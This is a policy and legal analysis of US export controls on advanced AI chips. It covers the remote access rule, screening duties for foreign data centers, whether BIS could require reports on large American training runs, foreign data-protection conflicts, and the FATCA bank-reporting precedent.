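BIS excluded "commercial recommender systems" from the requirement. These systems choose which products or videos to show each person, and BIS gave online retailers and social media companies as examples of their users. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced general models.

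The operator of a data center in Norway would therefore not need a license under § 744.24 to rent 5,000 H100s to a Chinese clothing retailer that uses them to suggest shirts to its customers. The operator would need one if the retailer used the chips to train a large language model.

To rely on the exclusion, an operator has to know what its customer is doing as well as who the customer is. The same chips can be used for work inside and outside the exclusion, and a company such as ByteDance does both. BIS evidently expects operators to tell the two apart, or at least to obtain credible assurances from their customers. This screening is more demanding than checking where a company has its headquarters, and it is closer to what an operator would have to do to identify a training run by an American developer.

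### Screening and reporting

BIS wrote that data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters must perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including on "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. That wording has no minimum shareholding, whereas the cloud rule proposed in January 2024 set a 25% ownership threshold.

Operators have to learn more about a customer than whether it meets the criteria for a license. If a Chinese fund owns 10% of a Singaporean software company, the operator should discover the stake, but the stake alone does not trigger the license requirement, because the company's headquarters and ultimate parent are outside China. It might still lead the operator to ask who really controls the company and for whom it is renting the computers.

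An operator therefore has to check all its large customers, including Americans, since it cannot know which ones are Chinese until it has looked. But checking a customer is different from reporting it to the government:

| Part of the rule | What a company has to find out | What goes to BIS |
|---|---|---|
| New chips for a data center that serves Chinese companies | The customers' headquarters, ultimate parents and computing power | A license application, if the computing power is above the threshold |
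| Change of use after delivery | The same, for new and growing customers | A license application, if the change takes them above the threshold |
| Services that began before the rule | The same, for existing customers | A license application, in time for a decision by February 17, 2027 |
| Recommender systems | What the customer uses the chips for | No application under § 744.24 |
| Chips for the five countries | Where the recipient and its ultimate parent have their headquarters | A license application, or reports if the recipient is American |

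The requirements in the first four rows are duties to screen customers. The operator or its supplier contacts BIS only if the screening shows that a license is needed, and then mainly provides information about the Chinese customers. BIS could ask for more when it considers an application or writes the license. Its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires a customer list, but only of remote users connected to China or seven other places.

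For the American developer in the example, screening in Norway would be short. The operator would ask where the developer and any ultimate parent had their headquarters, check the answer, and look for signs that the developer was acting for someone else. Once satisfied, the operator could rent out all 32,500 chips without telling BIS.

### A license requirement for five more countries

BIS chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, meaning that chips might end up in China or with users that BIS does not allow. The requirement applies whether or not a data center serves Chinese companies. It also covers transfers within each country, so one Malaysian company generally needs permission to sell its H100s to another.

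The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The Commerce Department will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion. BIS says it could respond with import restrictions, new license requirements, a lower status in the export control system and action against the companies involved. Governments outside the five therefore also have a reason to care how their operators screen Chinese customers.

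BIS exempted chips from this license requirement if they are going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that someone files the necessary reports. Microsoft could use this exemption to expand a data center in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor would need a license for the same chips.

The exclusion applies to the recipient of the chips but does not clearly apply to its tenants. If a Malaysian operator buys 32,500 H100s to rent to an American developer, the recipient is Malaysian. However, Morrison Foerster describes the exclusion as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users", so the operator could argue that its tenant is the end user and that it needs no license. BIS would have good reason to disagree, because under the EAR an end user is normally someone who receives the item, and the operator would still have the chips after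 the American tenant left.

The choice of countries also affects chip designers. The January 2025 foundry rule makes factories presume that certain advanced chips are restricted. BIS has now reduced the ways to overcome that presumption for designers in countries where advanced chips need a license. A Singaporean designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorized may find it harder to have its chips made in Taiwan.

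### What the reports on American recipients cover

Stan writes that the reports are monthly and that the American companies must file them. Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must file them, which makes more sense for an exclusion that applies to individual shipments. An American cloud company moving its own chips into Malaysia could be both the American company and the exporter.

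In its summary, BIS mentions only "certain reporting requirements" and does not link them to training. A seller would most naturally report which chips it shipped, how many, where and to whom. A server maker would not normally know whether the recipient planned a training run of 10^26 operations, or who would rent the machines.

Even a plain shipment report could be useful if the developer bought its own chips. BIS might learn that an American AI company had received 32,500 H100s in Malaysia, enough to complete 10^26 operations in 90 days. With monthly reports, BIS would probably find out before such a run ended, since the developer has to install the chips before starting. Under the October 2024 program, the first report might have come more than three months after the run. But BIS could only infer what the developer was able to do, and would not learn what it planned or anything about the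 model's safety or purpose.

If an American cloud company received the chips and rented them to the developer, a shipment report would probably name only the cloud company. The position of each kind of recipient is roughly as follows:

| Who receives the 32,500 chips | Is a license necessary? | What BIS learns about the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian operator in Norway | No, if it does not serve Chinese companies above the threshold | Nothing |
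| Malaysian operator in Malaysia | Yes | Whatever BIS asks for in the application or the license |
| American cloud company in Malaysia | No, if the reports are filed | Probably nothing |
| The American developer, at a site in Malaysia | No, if the reports are filed | Probably its name and the number of chips |
| Emirati operator in Abu Dhabi | Yes, as before | Whatever BIS asks for in the application or the license |

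The Malaysian row shows the largest change for American training runs. Until November, an ordinary operator there could build a cluster of this size without dealing with BIS. It now has to apply for a license, and BIS can attach conditions to it.

### What is left of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a year and a half after saying it would. This ended the worldwide license requirement, which was the basis for the country quotas. For the most part, advanced chips now need a license because of their destination only if they are going to the five countries or to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

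According to Morrison Foerster, BIS removed several license exceptions and the control on the weights of large closed AI models, including that control's threshold of 10^26 training operations. In § 744.24, BIS instead measures the capacity a data center provides. A license condition about large training runs would therefore need its own definition of "large".

BIS kept two parts: the Advanced Compute Manufacturing license exception, for manufacturing advanced computing products, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. § 744.24 depends on that reach to cover chips made outside the United States.

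The status of the October 2024 data center program is less certain. Undoing the AI Diffusion Rule's amendments should restore the program's original form, including the fuller customer reports. BIS amended part 748 of the EAR, which contains the program, but did not mention the program in its summary of the November rule.

If the program still exists, more operators have a reason to join, because advance approval is now useful to data center companies in the five countries.

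### Reactions in Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil

Malaysia has the most to lose from the rule. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On November 13, before BIS released the rule, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that banks had halted about half of the financing deals for planned data centers in the country as US officials looked into whether companies such as Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had diverted chips to China.

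*'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) describes how investors and lenders reassessed projects that depended on Chinese demand after the rule came out. These projects are exposed to both new requirements.

On November 18, the day before the rule was due to take effect, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data center operators should comply. He also wanted Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the treatment of services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once the United States had officially communicated the requirements. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought*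 (2026) reports a further call for guidance and support for companies trying to comply.

The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, was less accommodating. On December 1 he accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). This is nearly the reverse of how the rule works, since BIS excused American companies from the new license requirement. BIS can legally refuse a license without Malaysia's consent, but checking an operator's customers would be harder if the Malaysian government opposed the checks.

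Singapore responded more cautiously. Two ministries said on November 17 that they were talking to affected companies and US authorities, including about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). They added that Singapore did not condone companies using their association with the country to evade other countries' export controls. "Trusted access" could mean a form of advance approval, though the ministries did not describe one.

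In Brazil, commentators wondered why the country was on the list. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that BIS never explained the choice and suggests that the most likely reason is a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans to use a large data center. If TikTok used the chips only to recommend videos, the exclusion in § 744.24 might apply, but the separate license requirement for chips going to Brazil would remain.

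Companies and governments can submit comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that they address the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked data centers. The deadline for existing services is 29 days later, so operators with large Chinese customers have to apply for licenses without knowing whether BIS will change the threshold or the way it adds up linked data centers.

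## Whether a license condition could require reports on American developers

BIS has asked foreign data centers to name all their customers, including Americans, only in return for advance approval. It has apparently never given a data center that approval. To require reports on American developers now, BIS would need a license to attach the condition to, and the requirement would have to serve a purpose that the Export Control Reform Act allows.

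### Where there is a license to attach a condition to

Part 736 of the EAR, BIS's *General Prohibitions*, allows a company to go ahead with a transaction unless the regulations expressly require a license. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which a foreign operator buys 32,500 H100s and rents them to an American developer for a training run of 10^26 operations. It assumes that the operator is based in the same country as its data center and buys the chips while the rules in question apply.

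| Rules | Norway | Abu Dhabi | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 program | No license, so no condition | License or advance approval, so a condition is possible | No license, so no condition |
| AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | License exception, with the same terms for everyone | License or national approval, so a condition is possible | License or national approval, so a condition is possible |
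| Remote access rule | No license, so no condition, unless the operator has large Chinese customers | License, so a condition is possible | License, so a condition is possible |

A license exception can also impose duties, and General Prohibition Nine makes it a violation to break its terms. But BIS writes those terms for everyone who uses the exception, so it would have had to change the regulation to make one Norwegian operator report its American customers under the AI Diffusion Rule's exception.

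Under the remote access rule, if the operator in Norway also rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer, its suppliers need a license for any new chips they send to that data center. BIS could then attach a reporting condition that covers all the operator's customers, including the American one. The operator could avoid this by turning the Chinese customer away. An American developer that wanted to stay out of the reports would therefore do best to rent from an operator with no Chinese business, the kind BIS trusts most.

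In Malaysia, an operator that bought its 32,500 chips in 2025 generally needed no license, and it does not need one now to rent them to an American developer. If it later sought a license for 5,000 more, BIS could ask it to report on the whole data center in return. A condition limited to the new chips would be easy to avoid, because the operator could put the American developer on the old ones. The AI Diffusion Rule offers some precedent for a broader condition, since its standard requirements covered an approved operator's staff, suppliers and investors as well as its chips.

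BIS could try to reach Norway in three ways. The commerce secretary can add countries to the five in the remote access rule, but BIS justified that list by the risk of diversion, and it would be hard to argue that Norway poses that risk. BIS could bring back a worldwide license requirement, but this would strain diplomatic relations, which is why it abandoned the last one. Or it could copy the design of § 744.24 and require a license for chips going to any data center that will host a very large training run, with an exception for operators that report such runs. The third option would not affect most trade, but BIS would have to explain why training by an American company is a use of chips that export controls should restrict.

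### What the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce control

The act gives the president two powers of very different breadth. Under § 4812 of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, the first covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of any item under US jurisdiction, by Americans or foreigners. The second covers the activities of US persons anywhere in the world, but only if they relate to:

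- nuclear explosives or missiles
- chemical or biological weapons, or whole plants for making the ingredients of chemical weapons
- foreign maritime nuclear projects
- foreign military, security or intelligence services

Training a commercial AI model is not on this list. To learn about an ordinary training run through this act, the Commerce Department would have to rely on its power over the chips.

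Under § 4813 of the U.S. Code, the commerce secretary can require licenses and, in connection with them, impose "conditions or restrictions on United States persons and foreign persons." The secretary can also demand such information from Americans and foreigners "as is necessary to carry out" the act, require compliance measures, and take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit. These clauses do not limit conditions to particular subjects or require that the information be about foreigners.

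The limits come from the act's statement of policy in § 4811. It allows export controls "only to the extent necessary" to keep items from adding significantly to another country's military potential in a way that would harm US security, or to serve US foreign policy and international obligations. Its more specific purposes include preventing the use of items in weapons programs, terrorism, threatening military programs and attacks on critical infrastructure, and preserving American military superiority. The policy also calls for American companies to remain competitive and for the government to keep evaluating how controls affect the country's technological leadership.

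Paragraph (11) makes this policy a limit on the government, which may use its powers under the act "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten paragraphs before it. Read literally, this requires every control to advance every objective, including coordination with other countries' export controls and support for the screening of foreign investment, which hardly any control could do. A more plausible reading is that a control must serve the policy as a whole and cannot pursue an unrelated goal. On either reading, BIS would have to connect a report about an American developer to national security or foreign policy, and the act does not mention the safety of AI systems in the United States.

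### How a condition binds an operator that did not apply for the license

The exporter, for example a server maker, usually applies for the license. The foreign operator is the "ultimate consignee", the company that finally receives the goods. It may never have dealt with BIS, but Part 750 of the EAR, *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, lets BIS direct conditions to it.

BIS can propose conditions while it considers the application. If it has warned the exporter that it intends to refuse, it can pause its 90-day deadline for a decision while the exporter negotiates changes and gets the foreign parties to agree. Once BIS issues the license, the exporter must tell the operator in writing which conditions apply to it, and the license can also require the exporter to get the operator's written acknowledgment. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* describe the duty to inform the consignee as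 standard license language.

The exporter is responsible for all license conditions except those directed at someone else. If BIS directs a reporting condition at the data center operator, a server maker that has passed the condition on should not be liable merely because the operator misses a report. That would matter to suppliers such as Nvidia, which objected in early 2026 to customer-screening terms that made it vouch for its Chinese buyers.

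Part 750 also shows that BIS already expects some consignees to file reports. A clause on moving goods between approved users gives "a reporting requirement that must be made by the ultimate consignee" as an example of a condition. If a foreign company had to report to BIS on American developers under someone else's license, only the subject of the report would be new.

The operator's own liability comes from part 764, BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*. Its prohibitions apply to any "person", with no exception for foreigners. They prohibit failing to do something that a license requires, and a separate clause prohibits failing to file a required report. BIS would have a much weaker case against an operator that never received the condition, so it would want a signed acknowledgment, much like the certification that data centers had to sign under the October 2024 program.

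An operator that signs must also be careful about what it tells BIS, directly or through its supplier. Under part 764, statements made to obtain a license remain in effect, and whoever made them must notify BIS in writing when a material fact changes. If an operator stated in support of an application that it would rent only to European companies, and then signed a contract with an American developer for most of its chips, it might have to notify BIS even without a condition about large training runs. But it could argue that the change was immaterial, since BIS had stated no concern about American customers.

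Conditions on an individual license can also end early, as they can for operators with advance approval. If the chips stop needing a license for that country, foreign consignees "who have agreed to such conditions" are no longer bound by them. A license generally lasts four years, which limits how long the exporter can ship. It is less clear how that term affects a continuing duty to report, so BIS should state how long the duty lasts.

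### Penalties for a foreign operator

The Export Control Reform Act caps the civil penalty for each violation at the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the transaction's value. If the 32,500 chips cost $25,000 each and the transaction is their sale, the cap would be about $1.6 billion. The operator would argue that a missed report is a much smaller matter than the sale. BIS would probably ask for far less than the maximum, but the formula gives it some room to negotiate.

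Willful violations are crimes. Under part 764, a court can fine the violator up to $1 million and imprison an individual for up to 20 years. These penalties do little to deter a company whose money and managers are outside the United States and whose own government won't help enforce them.

BIS can do more harm to a foreign operator by issuing a denial order, which cuts the operator off from some or all items subject to the EAR. Other companies must obey the order too. Depending on its terms, the order could bar Nvidia from selling the operator new chips and a server maker from repairing the old ones.

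The American developer could also be at risk. General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to "use" or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. If the developer knew that its operator was hiding the training run from BIS, BIS could argue that the developer violated this prohibition by continuing to train on those chips. The developer could reply that it was buying a service, which BIS has long treated as outside the EAR. But the 2009 opinion was about whether renting out computers is an export, and this prohibition can apply without an export. The developer's lawyers would probably want proof that the operator had filed its reports.

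### The case that BIS has the authority

The simplest argument for this authority is that BIS has already claimed it. Its October 2024 rule called for reports on customers of every nationality. In the Federal Register, BIS based that rule on §§ 4812 and 4813, including the power to take any other necessary action. The rule is evidence of how BIS reads the act, but no operator has had reason to challenge it.

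BIS can also justify a full customer list as a way to find Chinese companies that have fooled the operator, for example by using a Delaware subsidiary or an American intermediary. This argument supports collecting every large customer's name and ultimate parent, the same information BIS would need to recognize an American developer.

Asking for the size and timing of a training run is harder to justify. BIS could point to the danger of foreign theft, which exists even when the developer is American. A finished model is a file that someone with access to a foreign data center might copy, and § 4812 of the U.S. Code directs the government to protect "United States technological advances" from unauthorized transfers to foreigners. The largest runs tend to produce the models most worth stealing, and a report before the run would let the government check the site's security before there is a model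 to steal.

BIS also warned in October 2024 that advanced models could pose weapons risks, and in the remote access rule it added the risks of cyber-espionage, disruption of computer systems and disinformation. Several of these dangers fall under purposes in § 4811, such as preventing the spread of weapons and preventing attacks on critical infrastructure. A model with these abilities would be dangerous in the wrong hands whichever company had trained it.

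### The case that it does not

In both rules, though, BIS was worried about foreign adversaries. An American company that trains a model in Norway and brings it home has not added to another country's military potential. If the purpose of the report is to let a US agency test the model for dangerous behavior before release, the agency is regulating a domestic company's product, and the chips are little more than a means of getting the information. That looks like the kind of unrelated goal paragraph (11) rules out.

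The structure of the act supports the same conclusion. Congress listed the activities of US persons that the government may control directly, and AI training is not among them. In 2022 it added support for foreign security services to that list, which shows that it can extend the list when it wants to. A court might ask why BIS should be able to reach AI training indirectly, by making a foreign company report it. BIS would answer that the condition restricts only the operator and leaves the developer free to train whatever it likes. This is a good answer if the condition only requires a report, but it would fail if the condition stopped the operator from starting a run until the developer had passed safety tests.

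The power to demand information covers only information that is necessary to carry out the act. BIS weakened its position in November 2026 when it dropped the control on the weights of large closed models. While that control existed on paper, BIS could say it needed to know where such models were in order to regulate their export. Now it would have to explain why it needs to track models that companies can generally export without a license.

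Opponents could also cite the act's emphasis on American competitiveness. Reports about unreleased models are commercially sensitive, and a foreign operator that has to file them might charge American developers more or prefer other customers. The act also states that export controls the United States applies alone to widely available items tend to be less effective. This matters less for advanced AI chips, which few companies can make, than for ordinary servers.

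BIS probably can require an operator to identify all its large customers and their parents, because it needs that information to find Chinese users. It has a reasonable but less certain case for asking about the size and dates of very large training runs, as long as its stated reason is to protect against theft or weapons development and it uses the reports for that purpose. It would have a weak case for a condition meant mainly to enforce domestic safety rules.

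How the government uses the reports could therefore matter as much as their wording. The policy in § 4811 calls for sharing export control information among "relevant United States national security and foreign policy agencies", so BIS could comfortably give a report to the Defense Department. BIS would be more open to challenge if it routinely passed reports to a civilian office that decided whether an American company could release a model.

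### Why a court might never decide

Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, consider comments and defend the final version in court if someone sues. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from much of this. BIS cited the exemption from notice and comment, for example, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (November 2026). The act also exempts BIS's work under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review, which people normally use to challenge an agency's decision as unreasonable or outside its powers. BIS would not need a new rule to put a condition in an individual license.

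A company could still sue by claiming that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had violated the Constitution, or had so plainly exceeded the act that a court should step in despite the exemption. The second kind of claim rarely succeeds. An operator could also break the condition and contest the penalty. BIS's enforcement procedures allow for review of final decisions in a federal district court "as authorized by law". But few operators would risk their supply of chips to contest a requirement to report one customer.

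The question might come up earlier, inside the government. If an operator refuses the condition and BIS intends to deny the license for that reason, BIS must tell the exporter the legal basis for the denial and any changes that would make it reconsider. The exporter has 20 days to respond and can later appeal within the Commerce Department. The Defense, Energy and State Departments can also review applications, and each must give the legal basis for any denial it recommends. Government lawyers would therefore have to put their legal theory in writing, though probably not in public.

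If a court did reach the question, it might not read BIS's authority broadly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency could claim a power of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it told courts to interpret statutes without deferring to an agency's view. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), it held that a law allowing the president to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not authorize tariffs, even though tariffs bear on foreign affairs.

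BIS would have a good chance of defending one narrow condition, because the act expressly mentions license conditions and a reporting duty for a few foreign data centers is much smaller than any tariff program. The more BIS used such conditions as a general system for supervising American AI developers, the more the case would resemble the ones that agencies have lost.

### An illustrative condition

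BIS has not published a license condition that requires reports on large training runs by Americans. The following wording is this report's own illustration:

1. The operator must report to BIS any training run that it knows will use at least 10^26 operations, if any part of the run will take place at a data center that receives chips under this license.
2. The report must name the customer, the company training the model if that is a different company, and the headquarters and ultimate parent of each. This applies to customers of every nationality, including Americans.
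3. The report must give the expected start and end dates and the estimated number of operations. The operator may rely on the customer's written estimate unless it has reason to doubt it.
4. The operator must file the report within 15 days of learning about the run and before the run begins. If it learns about the run later, it must report immediately.
5. Within 15 days after the run ends, the operator must report the number of operations used.

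Most of these elements have some basis in BIS's earlier rules and proposals:

| Element | Closest existing text | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights | Same number, but BIS has repealed the control |
| Customer's identity | Customer list in the October 2024 program | Very close, since the list included Americans |
| Company behind an intermediary | "Direct or indirect" access in the remote access rule | Similar, but only for Chinese companies |
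| Ultimate parent | Customer checks under the remote access rule | Operators must already find this out, but need not report it for Americans |
| Operations used | Estimate in the cloud rule proposed in January 2024 | Similar, but BIS never adopted it and it left out Americans |
| Deadline | 15 days in the cloud proposal | Same period, but under a different law |

Requiring operators to report a customer's identity and ultimate parent would be easiest to defend, since they have to learn both anyway and would only have to send them to BIS.

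The threshold needs a new justification if it is used for reports on American training runs. BIS could argue that larger models are more attractive to thieves and more likely to have dangerous abilities. It could instead base the threshold on TPP, as it does in § 744.24, but it would then receive reports about customers who rent many chips without training a large model.

The number of operations is the weakest element legally, because it does little to show whether the customer is secretly Chinese. BIS could drop the fifth paragraph if it wanted a more cautious condition, but it would then know what the developer had planned and not what the developer had actually done.

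The deadlines would make the reports much more useful than those in the October 2024 program. Suppose the operator signs a contract with the developer on June 1 for a run from July 1 to September 28. It would have to report the plan by June 16 and the result by October 13, instead of waiting until January 15.

The condition's first paragraph covers the whole data center so that the operator can't avoid reporting by assigning the developer to older chips. This may be the most contentious part of the condition, since BIS would be using a license for some chips to get information about others that didn't need a license. BIS could reply that a training run can use chips from more than one shipment, and that it can't tell whether a run uses licensed chips unless the operator reports the whole run.

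BIS would also have to consider the Paperwork Reduction Act, which generally applies once an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. BIS acknowledges in the Federal Register that it generally can't penalize anyone for ignoring a request for information that lacks a valid control number from the White House budget office. It could probably write the condition into two or three licenses without a new approval from that office, but would want one before making the condition standard.

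Even a well-written condition assumes that the operator's own country allows it to report its customers.

### A duty on the developer instead

The government could avoid much of this by requiring American developers to report their own training runs. This duty would apply whether they trained in Norway or Abu Dhabi, would not lapse when a country's license requirement ended, and would fall on companies that American courts can easily reach. A developer also knows how many computing operations it plans to use, while the data center's operator may have to ask. President Biden's October 2023 order, since revoked, took this approach under the Defense Production Act, a law on American industrial capacity, rather than under export controls.

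BIS would have trouble creating such a duty under the Export Control Reform Act alone. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4813, US persons need a license for activities that may support nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, even if they use no controlled items. BIS can notify a particular company that its activity requires such a license. In principle, it could notify a developer whose model seemed likely to help people make biological weapons. But it would then have to refuse the license if the activity would make a "material contribution" to such weapons. Because this power is meant to stop dangerous work, it is poorly suited to collecting routine reports about general-purpose models.

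A clear duty on developers to report would therefore probably need another statute, and a new act of Congress would be the safest basis. The government would still depend on what developers choose to disclose. A license condition on the operator's chips would give the government a second account to compare with the developer's, but only in countries where the operator needs a license.

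## Foreign law, host governments and the example of bank reporting on Americans

An operator that accepts a reporting condition from BIS still has to obey its own country's law. If that law forbids the report, the operator has to break one country's rules or give up the chips. Foreign banks were in much the same position after 2010, when Congress demanded reports on their American customers. Most could comply only after their governments reached agreements with the United States.

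### Which laws protect a company's records

The best-known obstacle is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway. Under Article 48, an order from a court or agency outside the EU to hand over personal data "may only be recognised or enforceable" if it rests on an international agreement. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, quotes this rule in draft guidelines (EDPB, 2024). The article leaves open the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad, but a foreign request is not itself such a ground, according to National Law Review's *EDPB Finalizes Guidelines on Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities* (2025).

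The GDPR would rarely stop a report on an American AI developer, because its transfer rules protect "natural persons", as the technology industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2022) points out. The example condition in the previous section requires information only about companies and their training runs. That information is not normally personal data, and the operator could leave out the names of the employees who signed the contract. If a condition also required information about individual owners, as the January 2024 cloud proposal did, the operator would need a legal basis under the GDPR to report it.

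The EU's Data Act goes further because it covers companies' information. Article 32, reproduced in Prighter's *Unlawful international governmental access and transfer of non-personal data*, requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU if that would conflict with EU or national law. The act's recitals, reproduced in Prighter's *International governmental access and transfer*, mention laws that protect trade secrets and contractual promises of confidentiality. A developer's plans for an unreleased model could easily be a trade secret.

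However, Article 32's rules do not cover data held outside the EU and impose no general ban on cross-border transfers, according to *International governmental access to data* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. It is also debatable whether the rules cover an operator's own records about a customer, such as the contract, or only the data that the customer keeps on the operator's machines.

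Where the article does apply and there is no international agreement, a provider may comply with a conflicting foreign order only if, among other things, a court in the country that issued it can review the provider's objections. BIS would have trouble meeting this condition because the Export Control Reform Act exempts much of its work from ordinary judicial review. The operator could argue that it was keeping a promise it had made to get chips rather than obeying an order. That argument might not be enough, since the duty to prevent conflicting access applies even without an order.

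Some countries also have blocking statutes, which restrict what companies may tell foreign authorities. A 1968 French law forbids companies from giving foreign authorities commercial or technical information whose disclosure could harm France's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. Switzerland's criminal code punishes people who reveal business secrets to foreign governments.

Contracts are the easiest obstacle to remove. A confidentiality clause often allows disclosures that the law requires, but an operator in Abu Dhabi could not be sure that a US license condition counts as such a requirement. The operator could avoid the question by having the American developer consent to the reports when signing the contract.

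| Obstacle | Whom it protects | Effect on a report about an American developer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Individuals | Little, if the report names only companies |
| EU Data Act, Article 32 | Companies and other holders of protected data | Could block the report, but the developer's consent would probably remove the conflict |
| French blocking statute | The French state's interests | Could block the report even if the developer consents |
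| Confidentiality clause | The customer | None, if the developer consents |

These European laws will matter less often than their prominence suggests, because most chips going to Europe need no license and BIS therefore usually has no condition to impose there. Conflicts are more likely in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates (UAE), or when a European operator with a data center in one of those countries keeps its customer records in Europe.

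### How the United States made foreign banks report

The closest working precedent is the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010. The United States taxes its citizens on their worldwide income, wherever they live, and Congress wanted to find those who were hiding money in foreign banks. It could not order every bank in the world to help, so it imposed a financial penalty on banks that refused.

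Section 1471 of the U.S. Internal Revenue Code requires anyone making certain payments from the United States to a foreign financial institution, including interest and dividends, to withhold 30% unless the institution has agreed to report on its American customers. A bank that refused and was due $100 million in interest on American bonds would receive $70 million, even if none of that money belonged to an American.

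To avoid the tax, the bank must agree to:

- find out which accounts belong to Americans, or to foreign companies with substantial American owners
- report the owner's name, address and taxpayer number each year, along with the account's number, balance, receipts and withdrawals
- withhold 30% of certain payments to customers who refuse to identify themselves, and to banks that have not joined the system
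- ask the customer to waive any foreign law that prevents the report, and close the account if the customer does not agree within a reasonable time

The law generally leaves out an individual's deposit accounts if together they hold no more than $50,000 at the same bank.

The comparison between FATCA and chip licenses is this report's own. In both cases, the US government wants information about Americans from foreign companies it cannot easily regulate, and those companies want something the government controls. The waiver clause would be simple to copy. A license condition could require the operator to get each large customer's consent to the reports and to turn away any customer that refused.

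FATCA has a firmer legal basis than a license condition would. Congress wrote foreign banks' duty to report American customers into the statute, while BIS would have to base a similar duty on its general power to attach conditions to licenses. Congress also required taxpayers to report their own foreign assets, so the government can compare the two reports. American AI developers no longer have an equivalent duty.

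### Agreements with 113 jurisdictions

When Congress passed FATCA, some governments protested that their privacy laws would not let banks report directly to the United States, according to International Tax Review's *US opens FATCA implementation to the world*. The Treasury Department worked out a solution with France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, and published a model agreement in July 2012.

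There are two versions. Under Model 1, banks report to their own country's tax authority, which passes the information to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Under Model 2, banks report directly to the IRS. GAO's *Foreign Asset Reporting* (2019) explains that the Treasury designed both models to remove legal obstacles in partner countries and make compliance easier for banks.

The U.S. Treasury's *Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act* page lists 113 jurisdictions with agreements, though some have not formally entered into force. They include most of the countries that matter for chip licenses:

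| Country | Status of its agreement |
|---|---|
| Norway | In force since 2014 |
| Brazil | In force since 2015 |
| UAE | In force since 2016 |
| Saudi Arabia | In force since 2017 |
| Singapore | Current version in force since 2021 |
| Malaysia | In force since 2022 |
| Thailand | In force since 2024 |
| Indonesia | Agreed in substance, not yet signed |

Malaysia and the UAE have therefore already accepted that their companies will identify American customers to the US government. The formalities can take years, but the Treasury treated Malaysia's agreement as in effect from June 2014, more than eight years before it entered into force.

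An agreement does not necessarily end the legal dispute. In 2023, Belgium's privacy regulator prohibited transfers of data about "accidental Americans", US citizens with little connection to the United States. A Belgian court annulled that decision. In April 2025, the regulator issued a new one, which found that the transfers violated EU rules on proportionality, transparency and international transfers, according to Freshfields' *Belgian DPA's new FATCA ruling adds pressure on EU-US data transfers*.

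In December 2025 the court sent 13 questions to the EU's Court of Justice, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *FATCA* (2025). Some concern Article 96 of the GDPR, which preserves international agreements made before May 24, 2016 if they complied with the EU law of the time. Mayer Brown's *EU Court of Justice to Examine GDPR Compliance of FATCA-Related Bank Data* (2025) says that banks could come under the US rules directly instead of the agreement. The dispute continued in October 2026, when the leader of a group of accidental Americans asked European regulators to keep their limits on large-scale transfers, as Law360's *EU Privacy Board Urged To Confirm Limits On Tax Data Swaps* reports.

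A new agreement about data centers could not rely on Article 96, because it would come too late. But it would need that protection less than FATCA does, since its reports would concern a few large companies rather than the savings of private individuals.

Under a system copied from Model 1, an operator in Abu Dhabi would report an American company's training run to the Emirati government, which would then tell BIS. The Emirati government would therefore learn when and where the company was training its next AI model. BIS's best legal argument for the reports is that they help protect such models from theft, so it would have good reason to prefer Model 2, under which the host government would consent to the reports but not handle them.

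### What FATCA has cost and achieved

The Treasury's tax inspector general (TIGTA) has audited FATCA several times. Its *The IRS Has Not Successfully Addressed the Highest Balance Foreign Account Tax* (2026) shows that the program has been very good at getting banks to report. About 120,000 foreign institutions filed reports for 2023. American payers also carried out the threat of withholding, keeping back more than $4 billion from institutions outside the system between 2014 and 2022.

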